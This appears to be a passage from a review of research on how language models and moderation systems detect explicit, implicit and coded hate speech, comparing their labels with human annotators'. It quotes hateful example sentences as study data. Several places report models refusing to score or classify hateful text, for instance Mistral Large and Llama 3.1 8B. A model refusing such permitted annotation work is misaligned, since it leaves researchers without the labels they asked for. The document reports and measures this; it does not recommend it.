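A system can give high scores to hateful sentences containing slurs without understanding how the slurs are used, so Fasching and Lelkes also put slurs into sentences of praise, such as "All [slur] are great people." When these sentences contained anti-Black slurs, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.86 to nearly 1.00, while the averages for OpenAI's service ranged from 0.02 to 0.14. Claude's scores were almost as high as for open attacks, so they seem to have depended on the slur itself.

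It is unclear which system was right. An outsider who praises people with a slur still insults them, while a member of the group might mean it warmly. The sentences had no human labels, so the study measures how much the systems agree with one another, not which is closest to human judgement. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, which makes its results less certain.

### Reclaimed slurs

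*Multilingual HateCheck* leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of its languages have no direct equivalents for the English examples, and *SEAHateCheck* leaves them out too. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on reclaimed slurs. Nineteen teams built systems to decide whether the writers of social media posts were using LGBTQ+ terms in a reclaimed way. Five annotators had answered the same question about each post. The last row of the table is calculated from the share of reclaimed posts.

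| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Reclaimed, by majority vote | 346 | 221 | 147 |
| Krippendorff's alpha among annotators | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Best macro-F1, from the post alone | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Macro-F1 for always answering "not reclaimed" | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The systems did best in Italian, where annotators agreed most, and worst in English, where annotators agreed little more than they would by chance (alpha = 0.16). Another five annotators might well have chosen different labels for many English posts, so even a very good system could not have matched the gold labels closely. In one English post, the writer says that they use an anti-trans slur only when working on cars, and that trans people are too fabulous to have their name shortened. The gold label is "reclaimed", although the car term is a different word that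 happens to sound the same as the slur.

The high Italian scores probably overstate how well the systems understood reclamation. In the Italian test posts, three altered spellings of an anti-gay slur appeared 61 times and were reclaimed every time, whereas "trans" appeared 456 times and was reclaimed only five times. A classifier could score well on these posts by learning which words people tend to reclaim.

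Smaller classifiers trained on the labelled posts won in Italian and Spanish. A system based on Claude 4.5 Haiku that used a database of reclaimed terms won in English but scored lower in Italian (0.79) than the organisers' BERT classifier (0.87). It was the only entry to use a proprietary language model, so the competition provides little evidence of how well such models do in general.

In a second round, teams could also use the posters' profile descriptions in Italian and Spanish. More than half of the systems entered in both rounds did worse with this information, and the largest gain was about 0.03, even though reclamation depends on the speaker. Some teams blamed uninformative profiles, such as "Music lover".

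*Qualitative analysis*, part of a small student project, discusses a tweet from *HateXplain* whose writer complains in strong language about taking down "knotless braids". The student annotators guessed from the braids that the writer was Black and joking about herself, and they called the tweet normal, whereas Claude and Grok called it offensive. But people can also miss explicit hate. Both students marked a post with an antisemitic slur and an anti-Latino slur as normal, perhaps because they overlooked the words. All three original annotators had called it hate speech.

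### Offensive language without a protected target

Posts can also be openly hostile without being hate speech. HateCheck tests this with sentences such as "Artists are parasites to our society," which abuses an unprotected group. The BERT model trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets classified 35% of such sentences correctly, and Perspective 63%. The newer models that Ng and colleagues tested did better and more consistently on this kind of abuse than on counter-speech.

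Melis and colleagues tested whether models distinguish hate speech from ordinary abuse when the prompt states the difference. One definition described hate speech as content with malevolent intentions towards a group or individual, which also covers ordinary abuse. Another added that the hostility must stem from characteristics attributed to the group. On HateCheck, the addition raised Llama's macro-F1 by 2.4 percentage points and changed the other two models' scores by less than one. Only 127 of HateCheck's 3,728 sentences attack an unprotected person or group, so the scores had little room to change even if the models applied the addition.

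A more specific instruction had a larger effect. When the definition said that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions don't count as hate speech, Mistral's error rate on harmless sentences that resemble hate fell from 35% with no definition to 23%, but its error rate on hate with altered spellings rose from 21% to 29%. Instead of asking for a single judgement, Girón and colleagues have the model answer ten separate questions, including whether the text targets a protected characteristic, and combine the answers with a small decision tree. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) asks GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models to sort posts into hate, offensive and normal, so they can label a post offensive without calling it hate.

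Many evaluations merge explicit and implicit hate. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) tested moderation models on GPT-HateCheck, a set of sentences generated by a language model, and on a collection of ten human-labelled datasets. The moderation models averaged a macro-F1 of 0.92 on GPT-HateCheck. On the human-labelled posts, OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.77 and Llama Guard, Meta's moderation model, scored 0.74.

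Real posts are probably harder than generated ones, but the labels also contributed to the drop. Machlovi and colleagues sorted everything into "safe" and "unsafe", and counted offensive posts as unsafe along with hateful ones. One "unsafe" tweet says only that its author ate yellow snow as a child. The collection also includes Reddit comments with slurs, and 98% of these comments count as unsafe, even where the word is a harmless homonym. A model that correctly recognised those homonyms as harmless would have scored lower.

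## How well do models recognise implicit hate?

Implicitly hateful posts usually contain no slurs for a model to detect, but early results were encouraging. When Huang and colleagues tested ChatGPT in January 2023, about two months after its release, it recognised 80% of 795 implicitly hateful tweets from *Latent Hatred*. It classified 146 of the rest as not hateful and gave no clear answer on the other 13.

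Every tweet in the sample had a gold label of hateful, so the 80% is recall, and a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The question asked whether each tweet was "implicitly hateful", which may also have encouraged a "yes".

This recall is less useful if ChatGPT also flags many harmless tweets. The study didn't include any harmless tweets, so the published result doesn't determine ChatGPT's precision. In the crowd's original labels, harmless tweets outnumber implicit hate by about 2.7 to 1. At that ratio, if ChatGPT caught 80% of the hateful tweets, its precision would be about 0.75 with 10% of the harmless tweets wrongly flagged, and 0.42 with 40% wrongly flagged.

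For comparison, a single crowdworker's vote matched the majority label about 83% of the time, judging by the agreement figures for all of *Latent Hatred*. That figure is inflated because the workers' own votes helped decide the majority, but they also had the harder task of telling explicit from implicit hate. ChatGPT's recall was probably not far below a person's.

The sample may have been easier than the implicit class as a whole. Huang and colleagues drew it from 6,358 posts that had a written explanation of what they imply. The crowd had labelled only 4,909 posts as implicit hate, so this set must include posts that ElSherief and colleagues added later, partly by searching with a classifier. The set also probably leaves out most of the tweets that their research assistants rejected as not hateful.

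### Gold labels and persuasive explanations

Huang and colleagues asked new crowdworkers about the tweets that ChatGPT had not called hateful, and also tested how ChatGPT's explanations affected their judgements. Three workers rated each version of each tweet on the same scale, from −1 (not hateful) to +1 (hateful), with 0 for unsure.

| What the workers saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| The tweet alone | −0.41 |
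| The tweet and ChatGPT's explanation | −0.52 |
| The tweet and the original human explanation | +0.29 |

If nobody had answered "unsure", these averages would mean that about 30% of votes were "hateful" with the tweet alone, 24% with ChatGPT's explanation and 65% with the human-written one.

Workers who saw only the tweet had much the same information as the original crowdworkers, yet they tended to judge the tweets not hateful. Some disagreement was to be expected, because the tweets that ChatGPT didn't flag were probably the least obvious ones. Still, many of their gold labels seem to depend on a reading that most people don't reach by themselves. The labels may still be right, since a reader may need to be told about a hateful meaning that is really there. But about a third of the votes were against "hateful" even after workers had read the explanation, so when a model disagrees with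 one of these labels, many people do too.

The human explanations were far more persuasive than ChatGPT's. They moved the workers' average score from −0.41 to +0.29, a shift of 0.70, while ChatGPT's moved it by 0.11, to −0.52. Huang and colleagues conclude the opposite because +0.29 is closer to zero than −0.52, but this ignores where the workers started. They also report the 0.11 shift as highly significant (t = −13.75). This can't be right, because each tweet's score moves in steps of a third, so the scores vary too much for such a small difference to produce such a large statistic. The figure would fit the gap between the two kinds of explanation, but the 0.11 shift is of borderline significance at best.

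Other workers rated explanations for 100 tweets on a seven-point scale. They found ChatGPT's clearer than the human ones (5.39 compared with 4.68) and about equally informative. Part of the difference may be style, since ChatGPT wrote full sentences, whereas a typical human explanation is a phrase such as "non-white people are enemies". Huang and colleagues warn that a clear explanation of a wrong answer could mislead people. Researchers who ask people to check a model's labels should therefore hide its explanations at first, because people who seem to agree with a label may have been persuaded by the explanation.

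### Scores with and without examples

A fairer test includes harmless posts. An appendix to *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (2024) reports how four language models did on 1,000 test posts, half of them hateful. The researchers ran each model with instructions alone, then again with two labelled examples added, one hateful and one not. The table gives F1 scores.

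| Model | *Latent Hatred*, no examples | *Latent Hatred*, two examples | SBIC, no examples | SBIC, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B did terribly without examples but about as well as the other models with them. The researchers conclude that examples help models detect implicit hate. But two posts can hardly teach a model much about irony or insinuation, so the examples probably fixed a simpler problem.

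Refusals are one possible explanation for the low scores. Models sometimes decline to handle hateful text, and an evaluation may count a refusal as a wrong answer. The paper doesn't report how many answers were refusals or otherwise unusable. If the scores are macro-F1, the measure the paper uses to select its own models, then a model that gave every post the same label would score 0.33 on a balanced test. Llama 3 8B scored only slightly higher, so it may have given almost every post the same label.

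Haiku's 0.16 is harder to explain by bad judgement. A model that gave a valid answer to every post would have to be wrong on more than 80% of them to score so low, and anyone could then get excellent labels by reversing its answers. It is more likely that many of Haiku's answers were refusals or came in a form that the researchers' program couldn't read. (If the scores are instead F1 for the hateful class alone, 0.16 could simply mean that Haiku rarely flagged anything.)

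Llama 3 70B's improvement on SBIC, from 0.58 to 0.73, may instead have come from an example showing that SBIC's offensiveness label is much broader than hate speech. The two models that already did well gained about 0.03 on *Latent Hatred*, which is small enough to be partly chance.

Larger and newer models seldom fail to answer. *Large Language Model Hacking*, a study of how labelling errors distort later statistics, asked 18 models to label 9,998 tweets as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither, the three categories from *Latent Hatred*. Sixteen of the models gave unusable answers at most 0.1% of the time, while the two smallest Llama models did so 9% and 10% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, the successor to one of the models that collapsed, always gave a usable label. A very low score from a model given no examples is therefore weak evidence of how well it understands implicit hate, unless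 the researchers also report how many of its answers were valid.

### Prompted models and trained classifiers

The same 2024 paper tested RoBERTa, a small language model similar to BERT, after training it on one dataset's labels. Its macro-F1 depended heavily on whether the test posts came from the same dataset.

| Trained on | Tested on *Latent Hatred* | Tested on SBIC | Tested on *ToxiGen* |
|---|---|---|---|
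| *Latent Hatred* | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| SBIC | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

Given two examples in the prompt, all four prompted models did somewhat worse than a classifier trained on the same dataset, but much better than one trained on the other dataset. On *Latent Hatred*, for example, they scored between 0.72 and 0.77, while RoBERTa scored 0.80 when trained on that dataset and 0.60 when trained on the other. The prompted models were tested on a balanced sample, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 0.60 and 0.72 is probably real.

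This suggests that RoBERTa's high scores come largely from learning one dataset's topics, style and labelling habits. The paper's own method, LAHN, is designed to reduce this reliance by making the classifier compare each post with very similar posts that have the opposite label. When RoBERTa was trained on *Latent Hatred*, LAHN raised its score from 0.55 to 0.61 on SBIC and from 0.59 to 0.64 on *ToxiGen*. Prompted models still did better on SBIC.

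The *ToxiGen* scores are harder to interpret, because many of that dataset's toxic labels are unreliable.

None of these results compares explicit with implicit hate directly. The task in the 2024 paper is only to decide whether a post is hateful. *Large Language Model Hacking* does have models separate the two, but it measures performance with weighted F1, which weights each class by its size. The crowd originally labelled only about 5% of the tweets as explicit hate, so a model could miss all of them and lose about 0.05. A model that labelled every tweet harmless would score about 0.57.

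*Large Language Model Hacking* also lists human agreement on the three-way task as perfect, probably because the public file gives only one label per tweet. The crowdworkers often disagreed, so some answers that the study counts as model errors will match a label that a human annotator gave.

### Irony, grievance and stereotype

Sorting posts by type could show which kinds of implicit hate models miss. *Large Language Model Hacking* also asked its 18 models to sort 6,135 posts from *Latent Hatred* into the six types that the research assistants had used, such as white grievance, irony and stereotypes. The smaller models had trouble answering in the required format. Llama 3.2 3B gave an unusable answer 24% of the time, and four models with fewer than two billion parameters did so between 8% and 18% of the time. The other 13 models stayed below 1%.

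But this task can't show which posts a model would miss. People had already judged every post hateful, and "not hateful" wasn't a permitted answer. A model that labels an ironic tweet "white grievance" gets the type wrong, but it may still have recognised the tweet as hateful. The types also overlap. A sarcastic complaint that companies no longer hire white people is both irony and grievance, and even the trained assistants agreed least on irony. A better test would mix these posts with harmless ones, ask models whether each is hateful, and calculate recall separately for each type.

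A study of antisemitism shows in more detail what models get wrong, although it uses different categories and doesn't separate implicit from explicit hate.

### Eight models on antisemitism

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models, released between July 2024 and March 2025, on 11,315 tweets about Jews, Israel and antisemitism. Annotators had judged 1,953 of the tweets (17%) antisemitic, using the working definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), which describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews" and gives examples. Many governments have adopted the definition, but critics object that some of the examples, which concern Israel, threaten free speech.

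The most elaborate prompt, which Patel and colleagues call Guided-CoT, gave the models the definition and examples, then told them to reason in five steps:

1. Break the post into parts to understand how its author writes.
2. Look for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, ambiguous phrasing, quotations and news reporting.
3. Decide whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it.
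4. Compare the post with the definition and examples.
5. Judge whether the author's attitude to Jewish people is favourable.

With this prompt and a majority vote over 30 answers per tweet, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest F1 for the antisemitic class, at 0.66. Mistral 24B and QwQ 32B, a model built to reason before answering, both scored 0.58. A program that flagged every tweet would score 0.29. Without a human baseline on the same tweets, it is hard to say how much room there was for improvement.

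Patel and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B on an earlier version of the dataset, with 6,941 tweets, to compare it with a version of GPT-3.5 that other researchers had trained to detect antisemitism. Llama had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.78. For every 100 antisemitic tweets, it therefore caught 78 and wrongly flagged about 37 others. GPT-3.5 caught 80 and wrongly flagged about 49. Llama, which was prompted rather than trained for the task, had a slightly higher F1 score (0.73) than GPT-3.5 (0.70).

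Llama's F1 was 0.73 on this earlier version and 0.66 on the full dataset. The share of antisemitic tweets seems to be about the same in both, so the tweets added later were probably harder to classify, or annotators labelled them differently. A difference this large within one dataset is a good reason not to treat either score as a general measure of how well the model detects antisemitism.

The five steps helped considerably. Llama 3.1 70B's F1 was 0.09 lower without them, even with the same definition and examples. Patel and colleagues removed one step at a time and found that three were useful: the check for sarcasm, criticism and coded language, the distinction between promoting antisemitism and raising awareness, and the question about the author's attitude. Breaking the post into parts helped only the smallest Mistral model, and most models may have done slightly better without the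 reminder to compare the post with the definition.

This suggests that the models already contained a good deal of information about antisemitism but often failed to account for the author's purpose in using the words. Patel and colleagues designed the prompt on the same dataset they used to test it, which weakens the evidence somewhat, and the prompt might help less on other datasets.

Some models also gave answers that the researchers couldn't score. These made up 15% of Gemma 12B's answers and often used labels such as "Potentially" or "Cannot be determined without context". Llama 3.1 8B sometimes refused because it mistook the request to classify an antisemitic post for a request to write one. The five-step prompt cut its refusals to 0.07%.

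To compare all eight models when each gave a single answer, Patel and colleagues kept only the 8,555 tweets for which every model had answered "yes" or "no" with every prompt. This removed about a quarter of the dataset, probably including many of the most ambiguous posts. "Cannot be determined without context" may have been a sensible answer for some of the removed posts.

### Errors that all eight models made

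All eight models contradicted the gold label on 260 of these 8,555 tweets, even with the five-step prompt. Two of the researchers sorted these 260 into categories, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 before they resolved their disagreements.

| Category | Share of the shared errors |
|---|---|
| Offensive tone or language, or stereotypes | 28% |
| Quotations and news reports | 25% |
| Personal opinions | 21% |
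| Typos and off-topic posts | 8% |
| Sarcasm | 6% |
| Religious beliefs | 6% |

These are shares of the errors, not error rates. Sarcasm accounts for only about 16 tweets, but it may also be rare in the dataset, so the table doesn't show that models handle it well.

The mistakes in the largest category were mostly false alarms. Models flagged posts that contained a familiar stereotype or offensive term without accounting for how the post used it. In one sarcastic reply, the writer expects to hear next that "Soros doesn't control all Jews". All eight models called the reply antisemitic, but the annotators did not, presumably because the writer is making fun of a conspiracy theory. The tweet about Disney from *Latent Hatred* uses irony to hide its author's hostility to a group, whereas this reply directs irony at people who hold such views. A model that detects only the irony or only the stereotype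 can't distinguish these two uses.

The opposite error, missing a post that annotators had called antisemitic, was most common among quotations and news reports. One such tweet says that the television channel France 24 fired a Palestinian journalist for supporting her people and exposing Israel's crimes. It reads like a news item, and no model flagged it. The tweet about Identity Evropa that divided ChatGPT's answers similarly sounds like an ordinary question about politics. Models may detect crude stereotypes more easily than hostility in a neutral tone, but two examples are not enough to establish this.

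When eight models from five families all contradict a label, the label is worth rechecking too. The models may all be making the same mistake because they learned from similar text, but the annotators may also have made a mistake or had information that the models lacked.

### Coded language

Some implicit hate uses coded terms (dog whistles), such as "Google" and "skype", in place of slurs. To recognise it, a model has to link the term to its hidden meaning and distinguish coded uses from ordinary ones, because most people who write "Google" mean the company.

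The antisemitism study tested the second ability only indirectly. Removing the step that mentions coded language made the models perform worse, but that step also mentions sarcasm, criticism, quotations and news, so any of these could explain the result.

In the study, the models wrongly flagged tweets in which the writer had mistyped "likes" and accidentally produced an antisemitic slur. They also flagged a tweet about a promotional event for the baseball player Kiké Hernández, whose name resembles the same slur. In both cases, the rest of the sentence makes the innocent meaning clear. Models that make this mistake may well also flag harmless uses of ordinary words that can serve as code for hate.

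Old datasets probably also make coded language look easier to recognise than it is. The tweets in *Latent Hatred* date from 2015 to 2017. Journalists and researchers have since explained many of the terms that hate groups used then, and language models learn from these explanations. A model that recognises a code from 2016 may not recognise one that users invented last month.

### Missing knowledge, missing context and different thresholds

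A model can miss implicit hate because it lacks a relevant fact, because it isn't given the surrounding conversation, or because it applies a higher threshold for what counts as hateful. All three produce the same wrong label, but each needs a different fix.

ChatGPT's two answers about the Identity Evropa tweet show why its explanations are worth reading. Both linked the group to white supremacy, but the first found nothing hateful in the tweet and called the case unclear, while the second described the tweet as promoting a "white-centric future". The model seems to have lacked a consistent threshold for deciding whether an interested question about such a group is itself hateful. More background information would probably not have resolved this.

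Missing context is a different problem, because the information isn't in the text. The annotators of the antisemitism dataset could look at attached images, links, replies and comments, but the models saw only the text of the tweet. Patel and colleagues found missed posts for which the models' explanations included requests for more context, and they agreed that the text alone could not justify the gold label for some of these posts. A more capable model would not solve this. Part of the gap between models and annotators is therefore due to the design of the test, and a fair comparison would show both the same material.

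Thresholds are especially hard to match where people disagree about the definition. The IHRA's examples of antisemitism include the claim that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavour, but the accompanying note says that criticism of Israel similar to that of other countries is not antisemitic. Someone could understand a post and still be unsure whether it is antisemitic under this definition. One tweet in the dataset says that weapons made in Israel are used for genocide. All eight models labelled it antisemitic, while the annotators treated it as criticism of a state. The models had the definition and examples in their prompts, so giving a model a written standard does not guarantee that it will apply it as people do.

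Adding only the definition left F1 unchanged or slightly lower for most models. Adding the examples helped most of them but made Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 24B worse. Patel and colleagues suggest that these two had less exposure to the IHRA definition during training, since neither model's answer mentioned it when the question was what antisemitism is. However, the DeepSeek model's answer didn't mention it either, and that model's score did not fall.

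Experiments could separate the three causes by adding one kind of information at a time: a neutral fact, such as what Identity Evropa is, then the surrounding conversation, then a definition of hate speech. Huang and colleagues instead showed crowdworkers human explanations, such as "non-white people are enemies". An explanation like this contains no fact about the group and no part of the conversation. It states someone else's conclusion, so it can change a reader's answer without showing what information the reader lacked.

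## Do models flag more or less than people do?

A model with a lower threshold for hate than people have will flag posts that they consider harmless, and a model with a higher threshold will miss posts that they consider hateful. Both models can have the same F1, so it helps to compare recall with precision. Dividing one by the other cancels the number of correct flags and leaves:

recall / precision = posts the model flags / posts people label hateful

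A model with a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.60 flags 1.5 times as many posts as people do.

Whether a model flags more or less than people do depends partly on how common hate is. Suppose a model misses 30% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If half the posts in a sample are hateful, it flags 40% of the sample, fewer than the 50% that people flag. In the Gab Hate Corpus, where people labeled 9.1% of posts hateful, it would flag about 15%, many more than people did. A study that reports only one of the two error rates, or only the total number of flags, can easily mislead readers about how the model would perform on other samples.

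### Harmless posts on sensitive subjects

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Go To Extremes*, studied over-flagging in three models that are now several generations old: LLaMA-2-7b, Mixtral-8x7b and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave the models posts from *Latent Hatred*, SBIC and *ToxiGen*, with six labelled examples in each prompt, and asked in five ways whether each post was hateful. For instance, one prompt asked for a yes or no, and another had the model complete a sentence with "hateful" or "neutral".

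LLaMA-2 and Mixtral mostly had higher recall than precision on *Latent Hatred* and SBIC, so they flagged more posts than people did. Mixtral's recall on *Latent Hatred* was 20 to 50 percentage points higher than its precision, depending on the prompt. LLaMA-2 did worst when it completed the sentence and was fairly balanced when it explained its answer. GPT-3.5 was more balanced than either, and if anything flagged slightly too few posts.

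One of the harmless posts reads "vandals target black women Maryland home". It looks like a news headline and expresses no hostility to Black women, but it names a group and describes an attack on its members. Zhang and colleagues think this combination of a sensitive group and a sensitive topic leads the models to flag harmless posts. The harmless statements in *ToxiGen* seldom combine the two. One, for example, is about Muslims migrating to the United States in the 19th century. The models over-flagged these statements much less.

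The explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading examples. Nobody tested it by changing the words in a post to see whether the model's answer changed. The datasets also differ in other ways. The harmless tweets in *Latent Hatred* come from the accounts of hate groups and their followers, and often only two of the three crowdworkers agreed on the label. Some of the models' false alarms are probably tweets that the third worker also considered hateful.

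Results for newer systems suggest that naming a group is rarely enough to cause a false alarm. Fasching and Lelkes tested seven systems on positive sentences about 125 groups. Excluding sentences with slurs, five systems averaged hate scores below 0.02. Perspective API and Mistral's moderation service averaged about 0.1, and Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan. Praise is an easy case, though, and sensitive topics may still cause false alarms. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of TikTok comments about immigration, over-flagging was concentrated in comments about border control, although those comments made up only about 3% of the disagreements between the model and people.

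If models were less confident when they were wrong, researchers could send the doubtful posts to a person. Zhang and colleagues measured confidence in three ways, including asking the model for a percentage. They then calculated the probability that a wrong answer had more uncertainty than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. On *Latent Hatred*, the best method reached only 0.64 to 0.67, so catching many of the errors would have meant sending people a lot of correct labels too.

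### Models and people on one scale

Precision and recall compare a model with a single gold label, even though some annotators flag far more than others. Sachdeva and Boudol avoided relying on a single label by using the many-facet Rasch model, which earlier work on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus had used to compare Black and white annotators. In this model, the log-odds of one answer over the next milder one equal the comment's hatefulness score minus the question's difficulty, the rater's severity and the threshold for that answer. A rater with low severity therefore flags more.

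Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from human ratings, and estimated only the severities and thresholds from the language models' answers. A model's severity therefore measures how readily it flags comments that people have already rated for hatefulness.

Suppose a comment has a score of 1.5, the question of whether it is insulting has a difficulty of 0.8, and the threshold for "agree" over "neither disagree nor agree" is 0.7. For a rater with a severity of 0, the log-odds of "agree" are 1.5 − 0.8 − 0 − 0.7 = 0, so the two answers are equally likely. Claude Opus 4.6 has a severity of −0.49, which raises the log-odds to 0.49 and the odds to e^0.49, or about 1.63 to 1. If Claude gives one of these two answers, it will be "agree" about 62% of the time.

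The last column of the table shows the result of this calculation for each of the study's nine main models. The capability scores come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Capability score | Severity | Chance of "agree" in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9 | −0.18 | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | −0.26 | 56% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 41.9 | −0.40 | 60% |
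| Kimi K2.5 | 46.8 | −0.43 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.5 | −0.49 | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | −0.54 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 | 38.6 | −0.71 | 67% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3 | −0.76 | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.5 | −1.27 | 78% |

Severity matters most for borderline comments. If the comment's score were 4.5, a rater with a severity of 0 would choose "agree" over the milder answer 95% of the time, and Llama would do so 99% of the time. At a score of −1.5, they would do so 5% and 15% of the time, respectively.

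All nine models had lower severities than the median human annotator, so they flag more readily than a typical person. The difference is fairly small for the best models. People's severities also vary widely, so a model can flag more than the median person and still flag less than many people do.

Sachdeva and Boudol then extended the comparison to 33 models and found that the more capable ones tend to flag less. The correlation between capability and severity was 0.52, so capability accounts for about a quarter of the variation. There are plenty of exceptions, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is more capable than Kimi K2.5 but flags more. The more capable models may be better at nuanced judgements, but they also tend to be newer, and more of them reason before answering, so the cause of the trend is unclear.

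These severities come from only 70 comments, which each model rated once. More than 200 people rated each comment, so the human ratings are reliable. But the original scale was built on these comments, and they may not resemble the posts that researchers or companies would want to label. The order of the models in the table could well change with another 70 comments. It is less likely that all nine would cross the human median, although the four or five nearest to it might.

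### Broad on hate speech, strict on genocide

The models' severity varies greatly between questions. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term to the Rasch model that lets each language model be stricter or more lenient on a particular question than its overall severity predicts. Of the 90 terms (ten questions for nine models), 30 were statistically significant. Every model was more likely than expected to answer "yes" when asked whether a comment contained hate speech, but on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models were generally less likely than expected to choose the more hateful answers.

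In one comment, the writer swears at an immigrant and tells them to learn the language. About 65% of people called this dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did. Another comment describes violence against disabled people. People and models agreed that it was violent, but 75% of people also said it called for mass killing, while only one model did. The models seem to have read these questions more literally than people did. The researchers suspect that people answered more loosely, while the models called a comment hate speech whenever negative language appeared near a group's name, perhaps because of safety training.

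The wording of the hate speech question may have contributed. The question defines hate speech as hostile language about people's innate characteristics, "especially when the group is unnecessarily labeled". A literal reader could take any needless mention of a group as a reason to answer "yes". The human annotators used the same questionnaire, but people often pay little attention to a short definition.

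The nine models also agreed with one another about what counts as hate speech more than people did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 for the models and 0.66 for people). But the models' average agreement with the median human answer was lower on this question than on any of the other nine questions (a weighted kappa of 0.70). Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that people would give the same answer.

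Despite these differences, models and people rank comments in much the same order. Sachdeva and Boudol scored 5,990 comments on two scales, one built from the nine models' ratings and the other from human ratings, and found a rank correlation of 0.916 between them. If the order is nearly right, a researcher could correct much of the over-flagging by requiring a higher score before calling a comment hateful. This would work less well for borderline comments, because a correlation across the whole range from supportive speech to calls for genocide can be high even if the order in the middle is poor.

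The order of the questions also affected how much some models flagged. The standard prompt starts with sentiment and works up to genocide before finishing with attack or defence and hate speech. When Sachdeva and Boudol put genocide first and sentiment eighth, with attack or defence and hate speech still at the end, most models became stricter. The change was significant only for Grok, MiniMax, GPT-OSS and Llama, the four least capable of the nine. For GPT-OSS, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two answers fell by a factor of 1.84, which would reduce an even chance to about 35%. This corresponds to a rise in severity of about 0.61, from −0.76 to roughly −0.15, so the reversed questionnaire made GPT-OSS about as strict as GPT-5.4 had been with the original one. (The reversed prompt also left out an example from the question about dehumanisation, but this probably had little effect on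 the total across ten questions.)

### Different thresholds for different groups

A model could match people's overall rate of flagging and still flag comments about some groups more readily than others. Sachdeva and Boudol tested for this on the 5,990 comments by letting each model's severity vary with the group that a comment targets. Of the 126 terms, one for each pairing of 14 groups and nine models, 82 were significant. Every model had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims than its overall severity predicted, and so flagged them more readily. Most models also had a lower threshold for comments about Jewish people, while thresholds for comments about gay people were generally higher. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had higher thresholds and the less capable models had lower ones.

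The models may not be at fault. The Rasch model measures language models against human scores, and human annotators are more sensitive to hate against some groups than others. If the corpus's annotators tended to overlook hostility towards Muslims, a model that treated all groups equally would appear especially sensitive to it.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, avoided this problem by comparing sentences that differed only in the name of the target group. They used the 421 HateCheck templates that exist for all seven of its target groups. The four models they tested, DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, each had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless sentences) above 0.95 on HateCheck as a whole.

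Two of the models nevertheless missed more hate against women than against other groups. Hy4's miss rate for women was 8.3 percentage points higher than its average on the same sentences about the other six groups, and DeepSeek's was 4.4 points higher. Hy4 flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" but not the same sentence about women, which it described as personal dislike of one individual. On 30 templates, Hy4 missed the hateful sentence about women but flagged at least one other version, and its explanations differed in this way on 22 of them. A model's explanation may not reveal why it gave an answer, but the labels alone show that the standard changed with the group.

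Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt reduced the gap for women only slightly, and the reduction could have been due to chance. Adding the definition also raised Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and some of Hy4's explanations gave this omission as the reason for not flagging a sentence. Researchers who put a definition in a prompt should therefore check that it names every group the human annotators treated as protected.

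The gaps in false alarms between groups came mostly from the test itself. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 false alarms about Black people were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On identical sentences, the gap fell to 3.6 points. Wang and Song tested only small, fast models from Chinese companies, on sentences much simpler than real posts, so other models may not miss hate against women in the same way.

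### Dialect

Models can also apply a different threshold depending on the writer's dialect. Human annotators judge tweets in African American English more harshly when they don't know the dialect, and models trained on their labels learn the same bias. Prompted models learn from other text, but they seem to have a similar bias.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 20 short messages in both standard American English and African American English, with the same meaning, and asked 19 models whether each was toxic. Eighteen answered "yes" more often for the African American English version, and the average difference was about 9 percentage points. All 19 were also more likely to call that version angry, by an average of 15 points. These models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the bias also affects large, recent models.

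The experiment used only 20 pairs of messages, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The question was about toxicity, which is broader than hate speech. Törnberg collected no human ratings of the same messages, so the experiment can't show whether the models are more biased than people.

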